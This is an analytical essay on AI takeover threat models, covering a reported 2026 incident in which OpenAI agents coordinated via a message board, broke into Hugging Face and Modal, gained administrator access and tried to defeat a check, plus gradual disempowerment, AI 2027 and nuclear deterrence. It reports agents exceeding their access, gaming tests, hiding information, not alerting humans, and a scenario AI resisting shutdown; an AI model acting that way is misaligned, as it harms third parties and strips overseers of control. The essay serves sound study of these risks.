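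Linked failures can also hurt the copies themselves. Hundreds of the agents spent days trying to defeat a check they feared, but OpenAI had never set it up, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they had already worked out. Karnofsky compared AI and human populations by size, but a million copies with the same blind spot may be much easier to outwit than a million different people.

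### What the attack is evidence of

The attack is good evidence that copies of a model can coordinate on a large scale without any human telling them to. OpenAI had not asked for collaboration here and had tried to prevent it. However, an OpenAI researcher said the models had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, and METR could not investigate whether this explained their behaviour.

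The copies were trying to get through a test that would soon be over, so the attack is not evidence that they shared a long-term aim. Still, some of their work outlasted the agents that started it. One agent passed its notes to a successor with a larger budget, and after 13 July a new group found the message board and adopted a method the first group had used to prove who had written a message. A project can continue in this way even if none of the agents working on it has a goal beyond its own test.

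The agents also did not show that they could defeat a human institution, let alone all of them. They broke into Hugging Face and into computing space that a customer had rented from another company, Modal, but Hugging Face shut them out within days. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, noted that the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July and was outside the scope of the inquiry. Hugging Face's response therefore does not show that people had everything under control. Greenblatt also wrote that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. A group that set out to deceive them would have been harder to stop.

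The investigators and their readers disagreed about how alarmed to be. One investigator wrote that, compared with the cheating that AI systems had done six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She expected that within about another six months agents would be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and she thought the operation could grow as the company handed over more of its work. One reader asked how the takeover would happen and doubted that most of the possible methods would be available so soon. Another thought the agents were just trying very hard to finish a task, and that sending messages and hiding information were useful for that.

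These readers were partly talking about different things. The investigator measured how much more ambitious and cooperative the agents' misbehaviour had become, while the first reader asked what the agents had the power to do. The capability premise is about power, and on that question the first reader had the better case. The investigator's forecast also depends on rapid further progress, which the incident can't show will happen.

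Some readers refused to call the inquiry independent. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed the list of seven questions, and could remove non-public information from the report. METR accepted no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and said that except where it noted otherwise, the company had removed nothing important to its conclusions. But it admitted that it had made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. OpenAI had little incentive to exaggerate, and its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agrees on the main point, describing the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

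### Hardware, detection and AIs that side with people

The most obvious objection to the numbers argument is that people own the computers and can switch them off. Karnofsky accepted that this would make things harder for the AI systems, but expected a large population of them to find a refuge. The July agents were far from having one. They stopped when their runs ended, and some of those left behind waited for access to return when they lost it. But agents had gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's internal infrastructure, so owning the machines did not guarantee full control of them.

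One reader of Karnofsky's post took the objection further, arguing that even if AI systems killed everyone, they would need power stations, spare parts and robots to maintain it all, and that the robots of the time could not have kept even a small city's economy going. Another replied that the systems could use existing chips and scrap for decades while they built what they lacked. Karnofsky's definition of defeat also covers enslaving people, whom the systems could then force to keep the power stations running. The objection is stronger against sudden extermination than against conquest, and it will weaken as robots improve.

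A second objection is that people would see trouble coming. Karnofsky replied that revolutions also give some warning, but people start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of success. A reader pointed out that this applies to both sides. Nearly everyone would lose from an AI takeover, so people would have a strong reason to unite against it, which isn't true in most civil wars.

CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reported OpenAI's finding that the behaviour behind the breach had emerged more than two months earlier. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI investigated and replaced the affected system, which erased the messages on it. It restarted the experiments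 on 7 July, and by the next day new agents were communicating again.

The *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the safeguards on OpenAI's public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. If so, the company could have caught the agents with tools it already had, and detection is a better defence than this episode suggests. But detection can be expensive. METR estimated that it used about $400,000 in computing credits to analyse roughly a week of activity, and had to leave most of the reading to AI.

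The third objection is that some AI systems would side with people. Karnofsky answered that a balance of power among companies and governments doesn't help if their AI systems all coordinate against humans. This is true, but whether they would coordinate is the point in dispute. A critic argued that companies would use AI to supervise their AI, and that whatever helped AI systems trust one another would also help people check on them. If AI systems plotted by email, for example, a person could pretend to be one of them and ask about the plan. The message board had this weakness. For most of the week, anyone with access could post under any name, and the agents began signing messages only after one had accidentally impersonated another.

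The July agents did little to support the hope that AI systems would police one another. METR found one agent that refused to join because the attack was malicious. Another, which had helped start the attack, vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data. But METR found no agent that tried to alert a human, and at most six that considered it. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it.

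METR relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case did not make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. METR found no specific instance of Sol lying but could not rule it out. A different company's model might have been a better check, since it would be less likely to share the same faults. Developers could also give agents an easy way to report one another and measure how many use it. If most agents reported others even when their peers urged them not to, that would be strong evidence against Karnofsky's assumption that the copies would side with one another.

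## Gradual disempowerment, 2024–2025: people hand over control

Karnofsky asked readers to suppose that AI systems would coordinate against people, and argued that the systems could win. In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) later argued that people could lose control of their future without any such coordination or conflict, simply because AI does their work better than they do. They thought this could happen even if every AI system did what its operators asked. The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group led the work, and the six authors included David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who had led a team at Anthropic. They released a first version in January 2025 and published a shorter one that July at ICML, a large machine learning conference.

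In 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide for people choosing careers, the argument consists of six claims:

1. Large systems such as economies and governments roughly serve human interests.
2. Several things keep them doing so, including elections, consumers' choices and the systems' need for human labour and thought.
3. Systems that rely less on people and more on advanced AI will serve people less well.
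4. AI may win important roles from people partly because it pursues its instructions more ruthlessly, which would make the systems serve people worse still.
5. If one system stops serving people, others are more likely to stop too.
6. People could therefore lose their influence gradually and perhaps permanently, and in the extreme case they could die out.

The first claim is modest. Economies and governments produce wars and pollution, but 80,000 Hours points out that under them the human population has grown and people have become richer and lived longer. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions even that, asking whether a society whose public reasoning has already deteriorated could recognise the problem and respond. If it couldn't, society would be starting from a worse position than Kulveit and colleagues assumed, and their conclusion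 would be at least as worrying.

### Why institutions serve people

People control institutions explicitly when they vote or choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues thought that institutions also serve people because they can't run without them, which gives people a less visible kind of control. A government that ignores an election still needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, and they can refuse. A company that treats its workers badly enough will lose them. Nobody designed this second kind of control, and it would disappear without anyone abolishing it once the government and the company could get the same work from machines.

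Most people get their money by working. Bostrom estimates that capital receives about 30% of the world's income, which leaves about 70% for labour. People then spend their wages, and household spending makes up roughly two-thirds of the US economy, so companies mostly produce what households will pay for. If AI did the work, the 70% would go to whoever owned the AI, and companies would cater more to those owners and to one another, as in Critch's production web.

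80,000 Hours describes how the handover might feel to the people in charge. A financial firm's AI trades better than its rivals' staff, and a politician's AI adviser helps her win elections. Neither the firm's leaders nor the politician feel less powerful, and competitors copy their success. Later, a company's board tries to overrule its AI, and the share price falls because the AI had the better strategy. Officials who want to change a public service no longer understand the systems that run it.

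Culture also depends on people, who have to invent songs, beliefs and political ideas and pass them on. An idea that ruins everyone who adopts it usually runs out of adopters. AI systems can produce and spread ideas without suffering the consequences, which removes part of this check. Media companies might use AI to make increasingly addictive entertainment and then find that the same methods work in politics.

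In discussing the state, Kulveit and colleagues drew a comparison with rentier states, which get most of their revenue from a resource such as oil and so depend less on their citizens' work. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where average incomes are fairly high and the state has long given citizens jobs and subsidies. But citizens of both countries have no say in who rules them. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a government can deny people power when it doesn't need their labour, but much weaker evidence that it will let them go hungry.

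### How one loss could lead to another

When one of these systems fails people, they usually turn to another. They ask the government to regulate a harmful industry, or they strike and protest against a harmful government. Kulveit and colleagues worried that AI would weaken all the systems at the same time and that each loss would make the others worse. Companies that no longer needed workers could use their wealth to influence politicians and the media. A public that had learned from AI-made media to trust AI more than people would then vote to hand over more control.

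The same connections could also protect people. If people start with most of the money and all of the votes, they can buy media that serve them and vote to regulate companies. Kulveit and colleagues need to explain why harmful influences would spread faster than helpful ones. Their main answer is competition, since organisations that hand over control quickly tend to beat those that don't. This answer is stronger for companies than for governments, because a government can outlaw a practice for everyone in the country at once.

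### From a smaller share to too little to live on

People suffer relative disempowerment if they control a shrinking share of the world's resources, and absolute disempowerment if they can no longer get what they need. The first can happen without the second. As an illustration, suppose the economy grows tenfold while labour's share of income falls from 70% to 7%. Workers as a group then earn exactly as much as before. If the economy grows twentyfold, they earn twice as much. Bostrom had allowed for this possibility in 2014.

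The step from relative to absolute disempowerment needs the most support. A small share of a huge economy could keep everybody very comfortable, so people would not starve just because their share shrank. Kulveit and colleagues reasoned that people need a substantial amount of the world's resources to flourish. If AI-run companies could make more money from land, water and energy than people could afford to pay for them, people might be priced out without anyone intending to harm them. Something similar happened in the Highland Clearances of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when Scottish landlords evicted tenant farmers because sheep were more profitable. But those tenants owned no land and could not vote. People who own land or shares before they lose their jobs to AI will be in a better position, at least while the law protects their property.

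That protection would have to be much more reliable than it is today. A worker whose savings disappear can earn more, but people who live entirely on investments or a state payment have nothing to fall back on, so a single theft, bad law or period of inflation could ruin them. Retired people already live this way, and governments treat many of them well. But retired people vote in large numbers, and the workers who support them expect to be old one day. If nobody worked, no such group of workers would exist, and it is hard to predict from the treatment of pensioners how a government would treat a whole population of them.

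### Is the capability premise weak or strong?

The argument rests on the replacement premise, which is that AI will improve incrementally until it can outcompete people, on both quality and cost, in nearly all the roles through which they influence society: as workers, managers, officials, soldiers, artists and perhaps friends. The argument doesn't require a sudden jump in capability, one system far ahead of the others, or a system that seeks power.

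The replacement premise assumes little about speed and motives but a great deal about how much AI will be able to do. An AI that was excellent at hacking but couldn't do nursing would meet Carlsmith's threshold for an APS system, yet nurses would keep plenty of influence. If AI does nine of the ten tasks needed to run a hospital, the hospital still can't run without the people who do the tenth, and they can strike. A population of AI systems that could fill every role might also be able to defeat people if it tried. If so, the replacement premise would imply the collective one.

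The argument could rest on a slightly weaker premise, because some roles matter more than others. A ruler who wants to ignore the public mainly needs obedient soldiers and police, and AI could replace the human ones long before it could cook or teach. Under this weaker premise, people in some countries would lose political influence earlier, though the danger would come from the ruler as much as from AI.

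Kulveit and colleagues' argument also depends on AI progress being slow enough. In the discussion under *Gradual Disempowerment*, their post about the paper on the forum LessWrong, one of them described it as largely an argument about a long period of technological unemployment without breakthroughs in alignment or cooperation. He said that showing things are likely to move faster would be a good objection. The argument is therefore less plausible if AI passes through the human range in a few months, whereas Bostrom's is less plausible if that takes decades.

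### Kasirzadeh: harms that accumulate until something breaks

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, had already argued that catastrophe could come slowly by a different route. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024), published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025, contrasts two hypotheses. The decisive hypothesis concerns abrupt, large-scale events, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, that kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh compared this to climate change, in which each emission of greenhouse gas does little harm by itself.

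She built the accumulative hypothesis from systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a system affect one another. A disturbance, such as an error in a trading program, spreads to other parts of the economy, some of which amplify it. If enough earlier disturbances have weakened those parts, a small shock can push the whole system past a threshold, after which it changes quickly and doesn't return to its old state.

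Kasirzadeh illustrated this with a scenario set in 2040, which she called the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the scenario, fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids, and small laboratories with little expertise use AI to design pathogens. Governments watch everyone, so people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% own over 70% of the world's wealth, and companies have resisted the taxes needed for a universal basic income. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

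In Kasirzadeh's scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets crash, and people riot. Because nobody trusts the news, governments can't restore order or work together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Kasirzadeh argues that civilisation might have survived any one of these problems alone.

Of all the versions of the argument, Kasirzadeh's assumes the least about AI capability. Her scenario does not need superhuman AI, and the disaster would still happen if people remained better than AI at many things. Criminals, companies and governments do most of the damage, and she wrote that no single AI application in the scenario poses an immediate existential threat. AI must still be able to replace a large part of the workforce, maintain itself and help amateurs make weapons.

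Kasirzadeh has to assume more about how fragile society is. To the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects, she replied that the modern world is far more closely connected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. This explains how a collapse could spread, but not why it would be permanent. Economies recovered from the pandemic's shutdowns within a few years. To call the 2040 disaster existential, she would need to explain why the survivors could not rebuild, and the scenario ends before that question comes up.

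People often mention these two arguments about gradual harm together, but they predict opposite things. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, the economy grows and institutions become very effective, though not at serving people, whereas in Kasirzadeh's account institutions break down. A worldwide blackout would also shut down the data centres, which might interrupt the process Kulveit and colleagues feared and force people back into many of their old jobs.

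| Question | Kulveit and colleagues | Kasirzadeh |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains power? | Institutions that AI systems increasingly run | Nobody for long; criminals, companies and governments gain for a time |
| Over whom is the advantage measured? | People competing for the same roles | No general advantage over people is needed |
| What capability does the argument need? | Outcompeting people in nearly all roles that give them influence | Enough to forge evidence, attack infrastructure, help make pathogens and automate many jobs |
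| Does it need power-seeking? | No | No |
| What would count against it? | AI does most work, yet institutions serve people as well as before; or progress is very fast | Societies absorb repeated AI-related shocks without becoming more fragile |

Except for the point about fast progress, the answers in the last row are inferences from the two arguments. Kasirzadeh called for monitoring to find early signs of a collapse, but did not try to locate the critical thresholds. Until someone does, almost any series of bad events could seem to support her hypothesis.

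### What about resistance?

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticised both arguments in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) for leaving out people's reactions. He thought that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group treated technology as a force that acts on a passive society. He argued that they included feedback that makes the harm worse but none that slows it down, and that societies in their scenarios slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He expected people to organise against AI, countries to adopt it at different speeds, and some trends to reverse.

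This is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh. Her scenario includes protests and partial recoveries, and she expected citizens to resist surveillance and governments to respond with more of it. But Jedlička identified a real gap in both arguments. Each describes years or decades in which large numbers of people lose their jobs, and there are few historical examples of people accepting that quietly.

Resistance would make a smooth decline less likely, but it would not necessarily make the future safer. Jedlička mainly proposes that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a sudden social upheaval before any such AI exists. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing withdraw their money and cause it to fail. People who expect AI to take everything from them might similarly fight each other over it.

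### Would AI advisers warn people in time?

Ryan Greenblatt raised the most important objection in the LessWrong discussion. He argued that if developers can make an AI system do what its user wants at little extra cost, anyone in power can ask an AI adviser whether a planned change will leave them powerless, and get an honest answer. He didn't think people would need to cooperate for this to work. Shareholders, board members and heads of government all want to keep their own power, and he expected this selfish motive to keep most power in human hands.

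A co-author replied that the objection was good and that the paper had not directly addressed it. He thought the outcome would depend on how much people must give up to avoid a race to the bottom. If they must give up little, they may be fine, but if they must give up a lot, they may join the race even though they see the danger. Christiano and Critch's 2021 disagreement about company boards had similarly depended on the cost of supervision.

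Others defended the paper. One argued that once AI can simulate a human meeting in seconds, an organisation that waits days for its human leaders to decide will fail. Greenblatt answered that people don't have to approve every decision, as long as they ask for advice at some point. Another defender doubted that leaders really direct their institutions, since chief executives and prime ministers spend much of their time serving the organisation's interests. If AI systems served institutions in the same way, people would have nobody on their side to ask for advice. He imagined a citizen whose AI assistant tells her that only radical government reform would save her from disempowerment, but that it can't legally help with that, and then offers her mental health advice.

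An undecided participant pointed out that an adviser can't help someone who doesn't want to know. His example was officials whose rules forbid early testing during an epidemic. If half of them ask their AI how to change the rules and the other half ask how to follow them without embarrassment, testing may well stay illegal. Good advice helps a person as soon as they take it, but a treaty or reform may need nearly everyone to take it.

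Greenblatt's argument is convincing against the claim that all people would lose power, since that claim fails if even a few well-advised and selfish owners keep a great deal of it. The argument is much less reassuring for everybody else, because a person with no job, shares or office could get an honest warning and have no way to act on it.

### Everyone, or everyone except a few?

Several critics therefore expected that power would be concentrated among a few people, not that everyone would lose it. One asked for a simple story, plausible at each step, in which power ends up with AI systems whose values no human shares rather than with shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians. He asked why, if people were starving while the economy built gold statues to AI gods, no politician would win an election by promising to stop it. He granted that his position was far from airtight, but nobody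 in the discussion supplied such a story.

It is possible for everyone to lose control together. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that one party can lose control without another gaining it. It gives the example of companies that depend on the same few AI providers. According to a 2025 estimate it cites, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. A fault at one of them could disable thousands of customers without giving anyone new power. But such a failure would probably be temporary, so it does not explain how everyone, including the owners of the AI, could lose control permanently. The critics were right to ask for that explanation.

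The critics' version, in which a hundred people control everything, would also be a catastrophe for everyone else, and it could be permanent. But it has different causes and remedies. A society can use constitutional limits, competition law and checks on who commands the army against a small group of powerful people. These remedies are more familiar than ways of keeping a whole civilisation aligned with its members.

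### Votes and taxes

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a new kind of corporation for AI agents, considers whether such companies would speed up gradual disempowerment by accumulating resources. It argues that the main protection will be political, because humans will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) is much more pessimistic. It argues that democratic states already fail to control private economic power, and that this failure is by design, because their constitutions protect property from voters.

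The second view overstates the failure. Rich democracies spend around a fifth of their national income on pensions, health care and other benefits, and voters won much of that against the wishes of the wealthy. But they often won it when governments needed workers and soldiers. Several countries also gave many more people the vote during or just after the First World War. If elections were effective because governments needed people to work and fight, votes might count for less once AI removed that need. Nobody knows how much of democracy's strength comes from that need and how much from law and habit, and the answer largely determines whether the third of the six claims is true.

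Britain's monarchy shows that formal power can outlast real power. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he can't decide how to spend them. Voters could end up in a similar position, with elections that continue but decide very little. The monarchy's history also gives reason to doubt that such a transition would be quiet. English kings noticed that they were losing power and resisted. Parliament executed one after a civil war and drove another from the throne.

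Redistribution would deal with lost wages more directly. *Token Taxes* proposes taxing the text that AI systems process, and doing so before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. The timing is the strongest part of the proposal, since people can bargain best while the state still needs them. Norway offers some encouragement. It was a well-established democracy before it found oil in the North Sea, and it put much of the revenue into a public fund without becoming less democratic. However, its government still depends on a large working population, which a fully automated state would not.

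Kulveit and colleagues also recommended taxing AI revenue, so they considered redistribution possible. A tax could prevent absolute disempowerment while leaving relative disempowerment in place. People who live on government payments can be comfortable and still have no influence over what the government does.

### Evidence that people delegate, and whether they can stop

Most of this is argument about the future. In January 2026 researchers at Anthropic published a study of what people already hand over to AI, with Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, another author of the gradual disempowerment paper, among the co-authors. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated tool to examine 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, without showing the text to human readers. They looked for conversations that could do any of three things to the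 user:

- leave them with false beliefs about reality
- lead them to let the AI make their moral judgements
- lead them to let it make decisions or take actions that ought to express their own values

Severe problems were rare. The most common, the potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, or at most about 1,500 in the whole sample. Problems were more frequent when people asked about relationships, lifestyle or health. Some users had Claude write their romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges, including the emojis, and tell them how many hours to wait before replying. They appeared to send the messages unchanged. Others addressed it as "Master" and asked permission for everyday decisions.

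Two of the findings fit the gradual disempowerment argument. First, in the separate set of conversations with user feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues did not know what caused the increase. The kind of people who leave feedback may have changed, or users may have come to trust AI more. Second, users gave moderate and severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that trained its AI to please users could make the problem worse.

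The study measured something narrower than the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues described. It mostly recorded the potential for harm, because the researchers could rarely see what users did next. Its definition of disempowerment also excluded people who let an AI make every decision, as long as the decisions matched their values. Yet if everyone deferred in this way, institutions would stop needing human judgement, which is how the gradual disempowerment argument begins. The low rate of severe cases is reassuring about the chatbot, but a study of this kind could find no problem while that process was well under way.

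Sharma and colleagues suggested how the two might be connected. People will compete with other people who use AI before they compete with independent AI systems. If those users do more work but express their own values less accurately in it, and still win, more of the economy's output will drift from what people want. Researchers could test this by comparing what people produce with and without AI and asking them later which work they stand by. A few users in the study regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted and said they should have trusted their own intuition.

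A person who regrets delegating to AI can stop the next day, but an institution may find it harder. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that as companies and armies come to depend on AI, switching it off will do more and more harm, until it would cut off people's livelihoods or leave a country undefended. OpenAI could easily halt its agents' experiments for a few days after the outage in July 2026, because nobody's livelihood depended on them.

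A better test would be for an organisation that relies on AI for its daily work, such as a bank, a hospital or a ministry, to switch off its AI systems for a day each year and record which tasks its staff could still do. If the list of tasks stayed about the same while the organisation used more AI, delegation would look reversible. If the list got shorter every year, the organisation could measure its growing dependence early enough to retrain staff or keep people doing some of the work.

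## Who still defends the single-system premise in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, the year Kulveit and colleagues published their paper, two prominent warnings about AI still centred on one system or one company. Daniel Kokotajlo and several other forecasters released the scenario *AI 2027* in April. In September, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. All of these writers took the possibility of a decisive lead seriously, but neither warning depends on one AI system dominating all the others.

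### Yudkowsky and Soares: AI far beyond people

*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* quotes the thesis of the book it reviews, that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds an artificial superintelligence with methods like today's. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that their argument requires only that AI systems keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people. They thought it fairly likely that an AI would improve itself at unprecedented speed, but said their conclusion doesn't depend on this.

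The book nevertheless tells a story in which only one AI, called Sable, is clever enough to be dangerous. In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that a story about factions of AI systems would have been harder to write and more distracting. They also consider a single leading AI realistic. Their best guess is that a threshold separates today's AI from AI that can develop its own technologies, like the threshold between chimpanzees and humans, and that one system will cross it before the others.

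They compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron produces 0.98 new ones on average and explodes if each produces 1.02. If two almost identical lumps of uranium with these rates start with 1,000 neutrons each, then after 100 generations the first has about 130 and the second about 7,200.

The comparison shows how a small difference in ability could have enormous effects, but it doesn't show that the leader would remain the only system with that ability. A rival that is still improving may cross the same threshold soon afterwards. ChatGPT, one of their examples, had no equal when OpenAI released it, and they acknowledged that other companies caught up. The first system to cross the threshold would matter in the way Bostrom feared only if it did something irreversible before the second one crossed.

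In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares called it "a hard call" whether a single AI will dominate. They also used "a single AI" very broadly, to mean any amount of AI machinery that doesn't seriously compete with itself. By this definition, Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies would be one AI if they all worked towards the same end, so Yudkowsky and Soares may have such a group in mind even where they predict a single winner.

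If several AI systems did compete, Yudkowsky and Soares expected them to make agreements with one another that left people out. The systems might inspect each other's minds to check that they are honest, or jointly build a successor that both trust. People couldn't take part, because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from a trick. Robbing people wouldn't make a system look untrustworthy to the others, just as taking eggs from a hen doesn't make a farmer look like a thief. Yudkowsky and Soares imagined a city whose laws gave mice most of the property and all the big decisions. Most people would expect the humans there to take over, though nobody could say when.

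This argument holds only if AI systems are so far ahead that people have nothing to offer them and no way to resist. It also depends on every powerful system being indifferent to people, and Yudkowsky and Soares made an exception for a world in which one such system already cares about us. As with Christiano's influence-seekers, once the argument no longer assumes a single winner, it depends on how widespread bad aims are among the systems.

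Clara Collier thought the book still relied on a single superintelligence and a fast takeoff. In *More Was Possible* (2025), her review for Asterisk magazine, she also disputed the claim that humanity gets only one real try at aligning a superintelligence, arguing that people will have more than one if AI improves continuously. *Contra Collier on IABIED* answers that practice on weaker systems doesn't count as a try, because a failed takeover attempt may teach people something but gives them no experience of an AI strong enough to succeed. In the comments, Collier withdrew her claim that the book depends on an explosion of self-improvement, but maintained that its story makes sense only if the first AI with general human-level ability differs radically from the systems before it.

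The reply to Collier is right that failing against a strong enough system would be final, but whether a system is strong enough to take over the world depends on what the world can use against it. If AI improves smoothly, the newest system will also have to beat the slightly weaker ones that Carlsmith expected to guard it. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument therefore requires either that the newest system be so far ahead that the older ones don't matter, or that the older ones won't help stop it. They gave reasons to expect both, but neither follows from the claim that AI will surpass people alone.

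### AI 2027: a lead, then a bargain

Kokotajlo and Alexander's *AI 2027* gives more detail about where a lead would come from. In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its competitors and concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. By mid-2027 its systems do most of this research, and the company makes progress ten times as fast as it would without them. This leads to Agent-4, an AI researcher better than any human.

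AI 2027's own summary states that the leading country will by default gain a decisive technological and military advantage, and that the race will end in war, a deal or effective surrender. In the scenario, China is only a few months behind as superintelligence approaches, so the United States continues development despite signs that its AI is misaligned.

One of the two endings has no single winner. American and Chinese AI systems help their governments negotiate an apparent peace treaty, but are really making a deal with each other. They create a joint successor, Consensus-1, which inherits the distorted values of both and later kills almost everyone with biological weapons. The American AI has a decisive advantage over people, but it still has reason to bargain with the Chinese AI. *Contra Collier on IABIED* treats rival systems as relevant mainly because competition makes people less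 careful. That leaves out the bargain between the systems, which decides who controls the world in this ending.

In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), AI Futures Project observes that several companies were competing for the lead by early 2026, and supposes that this continues. Unlike in the group's original scenario, OpenBrain now has two strong American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only one month behind. In the original's more hopeful ending, OpenBrain discovers that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down. In the new scenario Agent-4 resists, as a comment under a copy of the text notes.

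A reader of the AI Futures Project post praised it for recognising the pressure on misaligned systems to cooperate. He doubted its picture of Consensus-1 as an impartial treaty enforcer because he didn't believe that people would stay in charge. In the revision, Kokotajlo and his colleagues cut the gap between American companies to a month, and could then tell a story of AI systems fighting for control. This doesn't show that they gave up the idea of a decisive lead.

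### When a state or a company gains the advantage

Another body of work applies Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" to a state or company that controls a superintelligence. In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (2026), Amadori, Behrens and colleagues sorted expert opinion into three camps. Holders of the dominance doctrine expect the first state or company with superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else. Holders of the extinction doctrine expect people to lose control of the superintelligence. Holders of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over many jobs without overturning the world's economic and political order. This last doctrine is nearly the opposite of the replacement premise in the gradual disempowerment argument, which Amadori and colleagues placed under the extinction doctrine.

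The dominance and extinction doctrines largely agree about how fast AI will progress and how powerful it will become, but they disagree about whether its operators can keep control. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by AI and takeover by the people who control it as separate risks. Evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other. A government could dominate its rivals with a hundred different AI systems, none of which could dominate anything alone. AI systems could also disempower everybody without first giving any government an advantage.

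Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the dominance doctrine's main sources, argued in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024), that automating AI research is enough to start an extraordinary feedback loop. Amadori and colleagues report the belief that any gap between competitors could then only grow, and that the leader could use AI to develop weapons and missile defences that leave its opponents helpless. They also point out that a democracy might not stay stable even if it won, because whoever controlled the AI could ignore elections and courts, and an engineer who had hidden a back door in it could seize power in a "snap coup".

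The winner could also be a company. *Could a company overpower nations* imagines a firm whose AI is so far ahead that a government can defend itself only by using the same firm's AI. If that AI were loyal to the firm's chief executive, the government would be relying on its opponent's agents for protection. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) claims that leading Western laboratories largely base their strategy on a singleton. It calls this strategy highly risky and contrasts it with a fairly stable world in which many AI systems compete and cooperate.

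In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI's own governance researchers Barnett and Scher (2025) examined a "US National Project", in which the American government races to build superintelligence and take control of AI development worldwide. They thought the project very dangerous and unlikely to succeed, and listed seven ways it could fail. China might overtake the United States, for instance, or automated research might yield too little to sustain progress. The project might also build a superintelligence without gaining a decisive advantage, because even a superintelligence might not be able to stop a nuclear-armed rival from striking back.

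This is compatible with what Yudkowsky and Soares believe. They never claimed that a government would win the race, and if people can't control a superintelligence, governments can't either.

### Why a nuclear-armed rival is hard to disarm

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy research institute, discussed the nuclear problem in a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez. Nuclear deterrence depends on *second-strike capability*, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one. This capability limits how far others can coerce a country that has it. Winter-Levy pointed out that the American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet the United States still can't force Russia to give way on matters Russia cares about enough.

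An attacker could try to destroy all of its rival's weapons at once, cut the communications needed to launch them, or shoot the missiles down. AI might help with each. Armies already collect more satellite images than analysts can study, and AI could use them to find missile launchers that move by road. Winter-Levy thought this could shrink the search area by orders of magnitude. But the defender can respond cheaply by covering roads with netting, building decoys, or driving its launchers faster.

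Submarines are much harder to find. They can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, radar barely works through seawater, and designers make them quieter than the sea around them. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker has to find every submarine. If ten are at sea and the attacker has an independent 95% chance of destroying each, its chance of destroying all ten is only about 60%. The attacker also can't rehearse on the real target, so a president would have to risk the country on a machine's assessment that every submarine had been found.

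Winter-Levy also doubted that superior technology would bring political control. The United States had far better technology than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan but lost both wars.

One reply is that a superintelligence might invent methods nobody can foresee. Winter-Levy allowed for this, but said that AI can't escape the laws of physics. An unforeseen method would also undermine the calculation above, because a new kind of sensor might reveal all ten submarines or none of them.

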